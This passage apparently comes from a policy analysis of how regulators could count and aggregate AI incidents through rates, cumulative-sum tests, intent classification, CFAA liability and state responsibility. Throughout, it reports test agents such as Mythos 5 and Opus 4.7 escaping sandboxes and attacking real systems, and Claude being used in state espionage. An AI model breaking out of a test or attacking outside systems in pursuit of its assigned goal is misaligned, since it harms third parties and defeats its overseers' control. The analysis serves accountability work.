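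Their simulation also suggests that scoring affects later reports. A supervisor who dealt with the highest scores first reduced severe risks more effectively, but could neglect widespread problems that ordinary users report. Users whose reports go unanswered may stop sending them, so the problem appears to shrink. The researchers built this feedback into their model rather than observing it, though it is plausible.

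Officials can set separate thresholds for several measures instead of converting every harm into points, so they don't have to decide how many euros an hour of disruption is worth. The EU's rules for financial firms take this approach, with thresholds that Gomez and colleagues list as including more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states affected, and a loss above €100,000. However, an incident can fall just short of every threshold, as the Grok images did on the Gomez severity scale.

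### Rates and the choice of denominator

A rate divides incidents by exposure, so that a company is not penalised for its size. If the invented company doubles its testing and its agents are no more dangerous than before, it should expect 8 incidents a quarter instead of 4. The threshold has to rise too, but it should not double to 18, because chance variation grows more slowly than the expected count. With 8 expected, a threshold of 15 gives a false alarm in about 1.7 per cent of quarters, close to the earlier 2.1 per cent. Because more exposure makes a real change easier to see, this threshold also catches a doubled rate about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent before.

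The best-documented rate for AI break-ins comes from Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4 runs in 100,000. If the six runs were independent, such a small count would put the underlying rate anywhere from about 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000, but they were not independent, so the uncertainty is wider.

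The rate omits most of what a regulator would want to know. A run that reached several hundred rows of live data counts the same as one that stopped when the model identified its target as real. Runs also have no fixed length, and those that ended in break-ins involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The July count left out the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, so both the numerator and the denominator were too low.

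The denominator of 141,006 runs also includes many in which little could have gone wrong. In two of the three incidents, the model turned to outside targets after failing to reach the fictional one, so the most relevant denominator is probably the number of runs with an open connection and a target the model could not reach. Anthropic has not published that number, but it must be much smaller.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. It also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise and ran it 150 times. The search, the simulation and AISI's test together give four very different rates for agents going too far.

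| What the numerator counts | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke into real systems, July review | 141,006 test runs | 4 in 100,000 |
| Runs that broke into real systems, wider search (7) | About 481 million transcripts | 1.5 in 100 million |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions on the live internet, AISI (10) | 122 test runs | 8 in 100 |
| Runs with a severely harmful action by Mythos 5, simulation | 150 test runs | 82 in 100 |

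None of these figures is the true rate. The 481 million transcripts include many in which a break-in was hardly possible. The simulation used software that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns that its absolute figures are probably too high. A company free to choose the denominator could report whichever figure looked best, so a rule based on rates has to define exposure as precisely as it defines an incident.

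Harm can also grow while the rate falls. If use grows tenfold while the rate halves, there will be five times as many victims. Rates suit the early-warning argument, which concerns whether the systems have become more dangerous, but a threshold for total harm should be based on the total.

Data on self-driving cars show why incident counts need a denominator, and how easily people can read too much into the resulting rate. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024 while the rate per million miles fell. They conclude that more driving, rather than worse driving, accounts for the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with an unchanged rate.

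### Change from a baseline

European law already has a trigger for minor events based on a change from baseline. Article 88 of EU Regulation 2017/745, which governs medical devices, requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable danger.

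The manufacturer has to state in advance, in its technical documentation, how frequent and severe it expects such incidents to be over a specified period. Its monitoring plan must set out the observation period and the statistical method. Suppose the maker of a glucose meter expects two false readings in every 10,000 tests and then finds five in every 10,000 over six months. Even if no false reading hurt anyone, the maker would probably have to report the trend. National authorities can then assess the trend themselves and order the maker to act.

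This is probably the most useful existing legal model for AI. It covers tolerable incidents, accounts for exposure, and requires the company to commit to a method before it sees the results. The AI Act has no equivalent duty to report a worsening trend.

Article 88 also has two weaknesses that an AI version would share. First, the manufacturer sets its own baseline, so a pessimistic forecast allows more incidents before an increase counts as significant. Second, statistical significance depends on the number of incidents expected. A company that expects 10,000 minor incidents and has 10,200 has a significant increase of 2 per cent, but going from one expected incident to three is not significant, because three or more would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The condition about benefits and risks filters out the trivial increase in the first case, but it doesn't help detect a possible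 danger in the second.

Gomez and colleagues point to a different kind of limit used in banking, the Bank of England's *impact tolerances*, under which a firm has to define the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for instance, that customers must never be without card payments for more than a day. Such a limit stays the same whatever the normal level of harm. If a chatbot had always harmed one user in a thousand, a test for change would never detect it, but a fixed tolerance could. A harm that rises from one case a year to ten may be well within any tolerance and still be an important warning. Gomez and colleagues would use both tests for change and fixed tolerances, reporting sudden spikes, sustained increases and crossings of a fixed level.

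Sustained increases need their own rule, because a rule that detects only spikes can miss a harm that settles at a higher level without a single dramatic month. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents, adjusting for media attention and the availability of the software. They found that the adjusted level rose in March 2022 and stayed up for the remaining 43 months of data, but never came close to their threshold for an outbreak. They measured availability by the number of "stars" that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the website GitHub. This is a crude substitute for the number of fakes people made, so the date and size of the rise are uncertain. Still, other harms could plausibly follow the same pattern.

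### Adding up small excesses

Factories have used a method for this problem since the 1950s. The *cumulative-sum test* keeps a running total of how far each period's count exceeds an allowance:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of incidents in the latest quarter, S_(t−1) is the running total from the quarter before, and k is the allowance. The official sets k between the baseline and the higher rate she wants to detect. If the baseline is 4 and she wants to detect a rise to 6, an allowance of 5 works well. The total then rises when a quarter's count is above 5 and falls when it is below 5. It cannot go below zero, so a company cannot use several quiet years to offset a bad one. An alarm is triggered when S reaches a set level, such as 6.

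| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents (x) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Running total (S) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

No quarter in this invented run reaches nine incidents, so the fixed count never raises an alarm. The running total raises one in the seventh quarter, after five quarters that averaged 6.2 incidents. A fixed count restarts from zero every quarter, so it ignores a fairly high count in the previous quarter.

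The advantage is small if the regulator tolerates fairly frequent false alarms, but larger if she wants them to be rare. These averages are for a baseline of 4 that rises permanently to 6.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more in a quarter | 12 years | 6.5 quarters |
| Running total reaches 6 | 17 years | 5.8 quarters |
| 10 or more in a quarter | 31 years | 12 quarters |
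| Running total reaches 8 | 43 years | 8 quarters |

The running total is less suited to detecting a sudden jump. Starting from zero, a single quarter with nine incidents brings it only to 4, while the fixed count raises an alarm at once. A regulator could reasonably use both rules, though this would produce somewhat more false alarms. The running total is also very sensitive to errors in the baseline, because they accumulate. If better monitoring permanently raises the count from 4 to 6, an alarm will follow just as it would if the agents had become more dangerous.

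### Testing after every report

Each quarterly check of the count carries a 2.1 per cent risk of a false alarm, which adds up to a 58 per cent chance of at least one over ten years. An official who checked after every new report would run an even higher risk. *Sequential tests* limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often officials check the count.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies such tests to databases of individual complaints. It tests whether any group's share of the reports exceeds its share of the population by more than a chosen factor, rather than whether the total is rising. For example, if men under 30 received 10 per cent of vaccine doses and the factor is 2, the test is for evidence that they account for more than 20 per cent of the reports.

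One version works like a series of bets. With 29 groups to watch, each group has its own imaginary gambler, who starts with €1 and bets before each report that it will concern that group. The odds would be no better than fair if the group were not over-represented, and in that case the gambler would have at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching €290. The alarm goes off for a group when its gambler reaches €290, which limits the risk of any false alarm across the 29 groups to 10 per cent.

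The researchers ran their tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. The tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 between 22 February and 20 April 2021, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the factor. They would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 to 612 reports, largely because the United States did not authorise the vaccine for 12-to-15-year-olds until May. Later studies confirmed that both groups had a higher risk.

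These results are impressive, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. They knew to look at myocarditis, whereas an official in January 2021 would have had to watch many possible side effects at once and use a stricter threshold to allow for this. The resulting delay might have been tolerable, since correcting for 29 groups postponed the alarm only slightly.

In a second, harder trial, Dai and colleagues used mortgage data to simulate complaints from rejected applicants. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups that lenders turned down unusually often despite healthy finances. The betting version needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average with a factor of 1.2, depending on who was assumed to complain, and about 4,600 to 16,400 with a factor of 1.8. Another version, in the least favourable case, had still flagged no group after 40,000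 complaints. A modest change in the threshold can therefore determine whether a warning comes within months or not at all.

A regulator could use the same method to compare AI companies. If one company's agents account for 20 per cent of all agent use but 45 per cent of reported break-ins, the test would eventually flag it. The regulator would need to know each company's share of use and how completely each company reports, because a company may be flagged only for reporting more fully than the others. Dai and colleagues account for differences in reporting by assuming a limit on them. If no group reports its harms more than 25 per cent more fully than average, a group over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75 must have at least 1.4 times the average risk.

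The test compares shares, so it would also miss a danger that grew everywhere at once. If every company's agents broke into twice as many systems, each company's share would stay the same. The method needs many similar reports tied to a specific system. Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of one-off accidents, so the dozen or so break-ins of 2026 would not qualify, though users' complaints about a chatbot might.

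### Why baselines for AI are weak

Nearly all of these designs depend on knowing what is normal for AI incidents, which nobody knows. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the public record contains too few incidents to establish reliable baselines and that developers hold most of the useful data. Until there are common definitions, each developer in effect sets its own baseline.

A small error in the baseline can greatly increase the number of false alarms. If the invented company actually averages 6 incidents a quarter but officials have estimated 4 from a short record, a threshold of nine will give a false alarm in about 15 per cent of quarters instead of 2 per cent. Projections from past counts can't replace an accurate baseline. Cebrian and colleagues' projections for 2030 range from below the current level to more than 2,500 incidents a month, depending on how well regulation works.

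Late reports make recent quarters look safer than they were. Incidents with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days, or nearly two quarters, to reach the AI Incident Database. An official who compared the latest quarter with an old one would therefore be comparing an incomplete count with a full one.

The systems also change too quickly for a single baseline, because AI companies release new models every few months and the models differ widely. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the share of runs with a severely harmful action was 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 82 per cent for Mythos 5. If a company moved its testing from one of these models to another, its incident rate could rise or fall severalfold within a week. The usual answer is to set a separate baseline for each model, but then there is very little data for each one.

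Abraham and colleagues conclude that officials should rely on a panel of experts rather than automatic triggers based on counts. The panel would decide which phase a type of incident has reached, from "rare" through "rapid expansion" to "endemic", much as health agencies did during the pandemic. Experts can consider things that a formula misses, such as a company suspending its fleet. But the evidence that this works is thin. In the self-driving case, the researchers interpreted the record themselves, without convening an independent panel, and mainly identified when companies had started and stopped driving in California. Expert judgement can also drift towards accepting more risk, as NASA's did before the Challenger launch. It might be better to require the panel to meet whenever a chosen measure passes a set level, and leave the panel to interpret the result.

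### Choosing the number

No statistical method can choose the threshold alone, because the choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous company or to investigate one needlessly. Suppose that one of the 20 companies has become twice as dangerous and the other 19 are unchanged. With a threshold of nine, the regulator can expect 0.41 correct alarms and 0.41 false ones a quarter, so half of the companies she investigates will have done nothing unusual. If she lowers the threshold to seven, she can expect 0.69 correct alarms and 2.1 false ones, which is about six more false alarms for each additional correct one.

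That trade-off is worthwhile if an alarm leads only to a request for logs, but few governments would halt six harmless training runs to catch one additional dangerous one. If the danger is a catastrophe rather than another stolen database, though, preventing it could justify a great many unnecessary halts. Once officials have a decent baseline, they can calculate how often a threshold will be wrong, but how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one danger is a political decision.

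## Deliberate harm, accidents, and acts by an AI that no person intended

Officials can calculate incident counts, scores and rates without knowing why the incidents happened, but they need to know why before they can respond. A government might expel diplomats over a break-in that a foreign intelligence service ordered, but doing so would not help with a test agent that got out of its sandbox. State-directed operations, criminal misuse, company accidents and acts by an AI agent that no person intended therefore need separate treatment.

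The best-documented *state-directed operation* appears in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group it named GTG-1002 using Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the group to the Chinese state, but its report does not set out the evidence for this. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take.

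In *criminal misuse*, someone uses AI to commit a crime for their own ends, such as a gang that clones a grandson's voice to defraud a pensioner. The AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, of which 193 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In a *company accident*, such as a faulty update that makes a tax chatbot give wrong advice, nobody intends the harm and the software is not pursuing a goal that requires it.

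An *unintended agent act* often begins with a company's error too. In Anthropic's break-ins, the error was an internet connection that should have been closed. Claude Mythos 5's next actions look much less like an accident, because it got past one obstacle after another to publish its malicious package. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that such an agent need not have malicious intent and may just be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority.

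Acts by an AI that no person intended are hard to classify as either attacks or accidents, because the steps look purposeful but no person wanted the result. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI from crimes that an AI commits. Some scholars use the term "hard AI crime" for a case in which nobody can trace the harm to a person's wrongful act. Most scholars still look for responsibility among the people behind the AI, which in the 2026 cases could include whoever designed each test and whoever failed to seal it off.

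### Classifying by entity, intent and timing

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a project at MIT, contains the most widely used classification of the causes of AI risk. It sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. The four kinds of case fit this classification as follows.

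| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| Faulty tax chatbot | AI, or the engineers | Unintentional | After deployment |
| Mythos 5's package | AI, or the people who ran the test | Either | Before deployment |

The last row is ambiguous because the definition of an intentional risk, an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", does not specify whose goal or whose expectation counts. Mythos 5 had planned to publish the package as a step toward its goal. Anthropic's goal was to measure the model's skills, and it did not expect anyone outside to suffer. One official could therefore code the event as AI and intentional, and another as human and unintentional, without either misreading the rules.

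Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI systems together and that they have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new cases the same way. The AI Incident Database's figures suggest that these limitations matter. Of 988 incidents classified under the MIT scheme, coders marked 416 as intentional but attributed only 281 to humans and 8 to neither humans nor AI. At least 127 incidents were therefore classified as both intentional and caused by an AI. That group could include break-ins by AI agents as well as cases in which an image generator did what a malicious user asked.

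The MIT AI Risk Repository also publishes its own analysis of the database, in which a language model classified the incidents. About half are labelled intentional in that analysis, compared with 42 per cent in the database's own figures. The difference may come from the method or from the set of incidents, but if a trigger counted deliberate acts, the count would depend on which source was used. In both sources, only about 2 per cent of incidents happened before deployment, which is when most of the 2026 break-ins took place.

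Two questions would separate the cases better than one label for intent: whether any person wanted the harm, and whether the AI system took goal-directed steps towards it. If no person wanted the harm but the system took such steps, the event is an unintended agent act. If no person wanted the harm and the system took no such steps, it is an ordinary accident.

### What intent changes

Intent makes no difference to the victim's loss. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace its credentials whether the intruder was a spy or a test agent. Intent also does not reliably indicate how much damage an incident did, since a clumsy fraud may do less damage than a bad software update.

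Intent does affect blame. Criminal law usually reserves its heaviest penalties for people who meant to do harm or knew that they were doing it. Someone who sees a serious risk and takes it anyway is *reckless*, and someone who fails to take reasonable care is *negligent*. These labels apply to people, so more than one can apply in a single incident. A gang that uses voice-cloning software to steal acts with intent, while the company that sold it the software may have been reckless, negligent or blameless.

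Intent also helps predict whether an incident will recur. An adversary learns from failure and tries again. ITWeb reports that Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents rebuilt their malicious software whenever security programs detected it. Two attacks by the same intelligence service are therefore a good reason to expect a third, probably by a different route, while two unrelated configuration errors are not a good reason to expect another.

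Unintended acts by AI agents fall somewhere between deliberate harm and accidents. An agent has no grudge against its victim, but copies of one model tend to behave alike in the same situation. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real system, it attacked the same company. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted from earlier points in the transcript. One such act can therefore be good evidence of how the model would behave in thousands of other runs, until the developer changes the model or the test.

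The *remedy* differs too. Governments can try to deter a spy service or a gang with sanctions, prosecution or the loss of access, and Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts. When the cause is an open internet connection, the remedy is to close it. Coco notes that an AI cannot feel guilt or suffer the consequences of a sentence, so punishing the model would achieve little. A fine may still deter the company from running the next test carelessly, so an unintended act by an agent can call for both repairing the system and deterring its owner.

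### Three counting rules

Suppose a country records six incidents in six months, all involving one developer's models.

| Month | Incident | Kind | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A foreign spy service breaks into a defence supplier | State-directed | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| February | A gang defrauds pensioners with cloned voices | Criminal | €350,000 | €550,000 |
| March | A faulty update sends customers the wrong bills | Accident | €400,000 | €950,000 |
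| April | A test agent breaks into a hospital's booking system | Unintended agent act | €100,000 | €1,050,000 |
| May | The same spy service returns with a new method | State-directed | €100,000 | €1,150,000 |
| June | A test agent gets out through a gap the developer had declared closed, and enters a university's network | Unintended agent act | €50,000 | €1,200,000 |

One possible rule counts only deliberate acts and raises an alarm at the third. The alarm goes off in May, but the three acts are two operations by a spy service and an unrelated fraud. The rule ignores the June break-in, even though it was a recurrence after a repair, which is among the best warnings available. Supporters of the rule could reply that governments should keep their strongest measures for people who mean harm, and that deliberate harm is becoming more common. The MIT AI Risk Repository found that the share of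 incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, although the underlying reports are voluntary. But the rule would discard 560 of 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and also the agent break-ins of 2026, because nobody is known to have ordered them.

If officials instead add up the harm from all the incidents and set an alarm at €1 million, the alarm goes off in April. This is practical because they can often estimate a loss before they know who caused it or why. The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise lists harms and does not mention intent. But officials can't tell from the alarm how to respond. The hospital break-in that set it off accounts for less than a tenth of the total, and most of the rest came from the billing error and the fraud, which need quite different responses.

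The third option is to keep separate tallies and raise an alarm when any one reaches two. The tally for the spy service reaches two in May and prompts a response to the government behind it. The tally for the developer's agents reaches two in June, and the regulator suspends the tests until an outsider has checked the repair. Both responses fit their causes. The two most damaging incidents raise no alarm because each is alone in its tally, so officials would still need to track total harm to catch such cases.

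Separate tallies also depend on classifying incidents correctly, which is hardest at the start. In April the hospital knows only that it has an intruder. If officials wrongly suspect the spy service, that service's tally reaches two a month early, and the government may accuse another state of something a domestic company's agent did. In July, Hugging Face likewise knew only that it had an intruder. Officials could provisionally count an incident with no clear cause in more than one tally, as long as they use it only to ask questions and not to make accusations. With that precaution and a backstop for total harm, separate tallies seem the best of the three rules.

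### How a second accident changes fault

A company's first accident may be hard to foresee. Once it has happened, the company knows about the risk, and a court will expect it to take precautions against another one. A second accident may be negligent if those precautions were inadequate, or reckless if managers understood the danger and carried on regardless. The Independent Tribune's newspaper guide to the legal questions, *When AI goes rogue*, reports that more frequent break-ins by AI agents could make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable, which victims would need to show in a negligence claim.

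The two accidents have to be similar for the first to serve as a warning. A company does not learn from a leak of chatbot conversations that its test agents can reach the internet. Even a similar second accident does not prove negligence, because a court would ask whether the precautions were reasonable, as well as whether they had worked. OpenAI's agents got out again in September, but by then its monitoring was much faster.

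Fault depends on when the company learned of the earlier incident. Anthropic's break-ins date back to January, but the company found none of them until July, so it could not have learned from the January case before the ones in spring. A court might still ask why nobody had looked. Dates also matter for Irregular, the testing company involved in all four of Anthropic's cases. Meta has blamed its own incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular. If Meta's test ran before anyone had noticed the problem, the repetition shows at most careless working practices. If it ran after 27 July, when Anthropic told Irregular what had happened, the repetition would be much harder to excuse. An early-warning trigger should therefore use the dates when incidents occurred, while a judgement about fault should use the dates when they were discovered.

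A warning can also come from another developer's incident or from research. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to a paper from 11 May on the same hacking test that OpenAI was running in July. The paper, which had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that agents looked for weaknesses other than the ones they had been assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden targets, but 90 did not count because it had reached them through a flaw other than the assigned one. This weakens any claim that the July intrusion was unforeseeable, though finding an unexpected flaw in a practice target is very different from breaking into another company. By 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed its cases, the programmer Willison (2026) was already calling the events "something of a pattern". After that date, no large developer could plausibly claim not to have heard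 of the risk.

Repeated misuse gives a company the same kind of notice. The users who asked Grok to undress people in photographs acted deliberately, but after the first few thousand images xAI knew, or should have known, what people were using its product for. In Coco's military example, a general deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. When it destroys a school, he cannot claim that the error surprised him. But international courts have generally required a high degree of intent or knowledge for most crimes, so carelessness after a warning may not be enough to convict him.

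### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), was written for human intruders. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a person who did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face would probably have breached it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI and how the case differed from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread out of control after a student released it in 1988.

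Whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers these incidents depends mainly on the word "intentionally". Under the text on govinfo, which includes amendments to 2020, it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is a separate offence to intentionally break into a computer and recklessly cause damage by doing so. As far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to enter the victims' computers. Fischer and Presta conclude that when AI systems act by themselves, it is legally unclear who is responsible.

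In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) take the opposite view, arguing that a company could be liable for recklessness if it switches off safeguards and runs a powerful hacking model with a link to outside networks. They cite an appeals court's decision to uphold the conviction of the worm's author, even though the worm spread without his further direction. They also cite a lawsuit in which a court let a hacking claim proceed against Porsche, which had sent cars a software update that allegedly damaged them.

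Their argument has a gap, because the offence requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. The worm's author wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, though neither may have intended the damage. OpenAI, however, had intended its agents to stay inside a sealed test. A prosecutor would need a way to treat the agents' access as the company's own, and no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI carries out the intrusion.

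Repetition might help a prosecutor prove intent. Suppose a company knows that in one test run in 100 its AI gets out and attacks a stranger's computer, and it starts 1,000 more runs without changing anything. The chance that the AI never gets out in those runs is about 1 in 23,000. Coco describes an argument in international criminal law that knowing a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events" can be enough for responsibility. An American prosecutor could try a similar argument, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept near-certainty across many runs as intent to enter any one computer.

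The CFAA already contains cumulative thresholds. A first offence of reckless damage carries up to one year in prison, but up to five if it causes losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damages ten or more computers in that time. In a federal prosecution, losses from a related course of conduct count together, so ten related intrusions costing $600 each could pass the financial threshold, although none would alone. After an earlier conviction under the Act, the maximum for reckless damage rises to 20 years. These provisions apply only once someone has committed the offence, so ten break-ins that nobody intended would not count towards any of the thresholds.

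Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but the Act bars claims over negligent software design, so they would have to bring those claims under other law. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company cannot escape liability by blaming the AI itself, but it can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility. An executive order of June 2026 directed federal prosecutors to prioritise cases of hacking with AI, but it does not remove the CFAA's intent requirement.

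Courts have barely begun to address these questions. The lawyer Wu recounts that in March a federal judge barred Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on Amazon for users. In August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claim. That case was easier because a person had sent each agent. Meanwhile, state officials are investigating, and PBS reports that the attorneys general of California and Alabama have subpoenaed OpenAI.

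### Operational failure or model conduct

In July, Anthropic had reasonable grounds to treat its models' break-ins as mainly operational failures. Claude had been told in its prompts that there was no internet access and had been asked to attack a target, and practice targets are often realistic. The connection was open, so Claude had not forced its way out. The research model had stopped on its own.

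The opposing view is that a model's actions matter regardless of whose mistake made them possible. Even in July, Anthropic thought that a human participant going to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. The three models also behaved differently after the same kind of operational failure, so the failure cannot explain everything they did.

Anthropic's later experiments support this view. Staff edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from that point. It acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When staff showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during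 the incident. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission to attack.

Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to anyone classifying incidents, since a model's statement that it thought it was in a simulation is weak evidence that the act was innocent. Anthropic still maintains that the models stuck to their assigned task and did not hide what they had done, but it was investigating its own products. It has agreed to an independent review by METR.

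Some critics think that attention to the models' conduct lets companies off too lightly. The newsletter AI Central quotes the security researcher Dan Guido calling the Hugging Face case "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, talk of rogue agents distracts from ordinary engineering mistakes. The warning is fair, but a break-in can require both an engineering mistake and bad model conduct. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly advises companies not to draw too narrow a lesson from Anthropic's original description.

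For a cumulative trigger, the two problems differ in where they could recur. A misconfigured test threatens only those it can reach, while a model that disregards evidence of harm could do so wherever it is used, although Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A break-in that involved both problems should therefore count in the tally for the failed safeguard and in the tally for the model's conduct, but only once in any total of harm. Closing the connection would then resolve the first problem, and the second would stay on the record.

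### Deliberate acts passed off as accidents

If accidents lead to milder responses than attacks, attackers have a reason to call their attacks accidents. A spy service could give an AI agent a vague goal, switch off its safeguards, leave it a way to escape, and express regret when it got into the systems of a rival country's ministry. The events of 2026 have made such a claim of accident believable, because several respected companies have given similar accounts that appear to have been true.

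The GTG-1002 operation shows how little human involvement an investigator might find. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. An investigator who saw only the victim's records could easily have concluded that the AI acted alone. Anthropic could see the operators' instructions because the operators were using its service, but a state that ran a model on its own computers would hold the only copy of the logs.

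The choice of targets may reveal a deliberate campaign. If a stray agent had a one-in-ten chance of hitting a rival's defence industry, three independent accidents would all hit it only one time in a thousand. This calculation requires the accidents to be independent, which Opus 4.7's four attacks on one company were not. Investigators can also check whether anyone used the stolen data, and how quickly the owner stopped the agent and warned the victim.

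Schneier thinks that the incident at Hugging Face would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. An honest Chinese developer would then have had to convince people with good reason to doubt it that the incident was an accident. Governments could apply the same standard to every developer by treating an incident as a possible attack until the agent's owner lets an independent investigator see the agent's instructions and logs, and the approvals staff gave. OpenAI gave METR's investigators some access of this kind. A company with an honest explanation can usually give this access, while a spy service would be much more reluctant.

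## When repeated acts between states add up in international law

Once investigators establish that a foreign government was behind a series of small break-ins, the victim must decide how it may lawfully respond. International law has two ways of adding small acts together. A *composite act* is a breach consisting of a series of acts or omissions that the law defines as wrongful in aggregate. *Accumulation of events* is the doctrine that several smaller attacks may together amount to an armed attack, to which a state may respond with force. Both concern the conduct of states, but private companies ran most of the AI agents that broke into outsiders' systems in 2026, and the companies' home governments are responsible only in certain circumstances.

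### From a breach of sovereignty to an armed attack

Lawyers often rank hostile acts between states by gravity. *Aggregating Illegality*, an August 2026 essay in Just Security, cites scholars who hold that each graver wrong includes the lesser ones, so an armed attack is also a use of force, an intervention and a breach of sovereignty.

| Wrong | What it takes | Invented example | What the victim may do |
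|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Interference on another state's territory without its consent; many governments require more than negligible effects | A spy service disables a ministry's computers for a day | Take countermeasures |
| Unlawful intervention | Coercion in a matter that the victim is entitled to decide for itself | A state shuts down a rival's tax system until the rival changes its foreign policy | Take countermeasures |
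| Use of force | Violence, or effects comparable to violence | Malicious software wrecks a generator | Take countermeasures; most states rule out force |
| Armed attack | Force of grave scale and effects | Malicious software makes trains collide, killing dozens | Use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally break international law, such as suspending a treaty commitment, which a victim may take to make the wrongdoer stop. It must be proportionate and may not involve force. A state needs no such justification for unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway, such as expelling a diplomat. Apart from self-defence, force is lawful only if the UN Security Council authorises it or the state where it takes place consents, as CCDCOE's *Use of force* explains. (CCDCOE is a cyber defence research centre in Estonia with links to NATO.)

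Accumulation matters most at the boundary between a use of force and an armed attack, because on the usual view a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, limits the term "armed attack" to "the most grave" uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects". CCDCOE's *Self defence* says that only cyber operations that seriously injure or kill a number of people, or significantly damage property, would undoubtedly qualify. The United States takes the minority view that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, so it has less need to add small attacks together. Governments also disagree about how minor a cyber operation can be and still break international law. Britain does not accept that violating a state's sovereignty in cyberspace is unlawful by itself.

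Repeating a lesser wrong does not always turn it into a graver one, because some wrongs differ in kind. A spy service that steals files from ten ministries has not coerced anyone, and stealing from a hundred would not change that. Repeated incidents are most likely to add up to a graver wrong when the two wrongs differ mainly in degree, as a use of force and an armed attack do.

### Article 15 and composite acts

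The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat many of them as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty. Article 15 covers a breach "through a series of actions or omissions defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when the state's latest act, added to the earlier ones, is enough to constitute the wrong, and it then extends back to the first act. If a state commits one act a month from January and the sixth completes the wrong, the breach occurs in June but covers the whole period from January.

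Article 15 sets a cumulative trigger but doesn't specify a number of acts or a time window, because both depend on the rule the state has broken. It also doesn't define what counts as one act. Just Security reports that the agent that broke into Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions. If each action counted as a separate act, that single intrusion would be a very long series.

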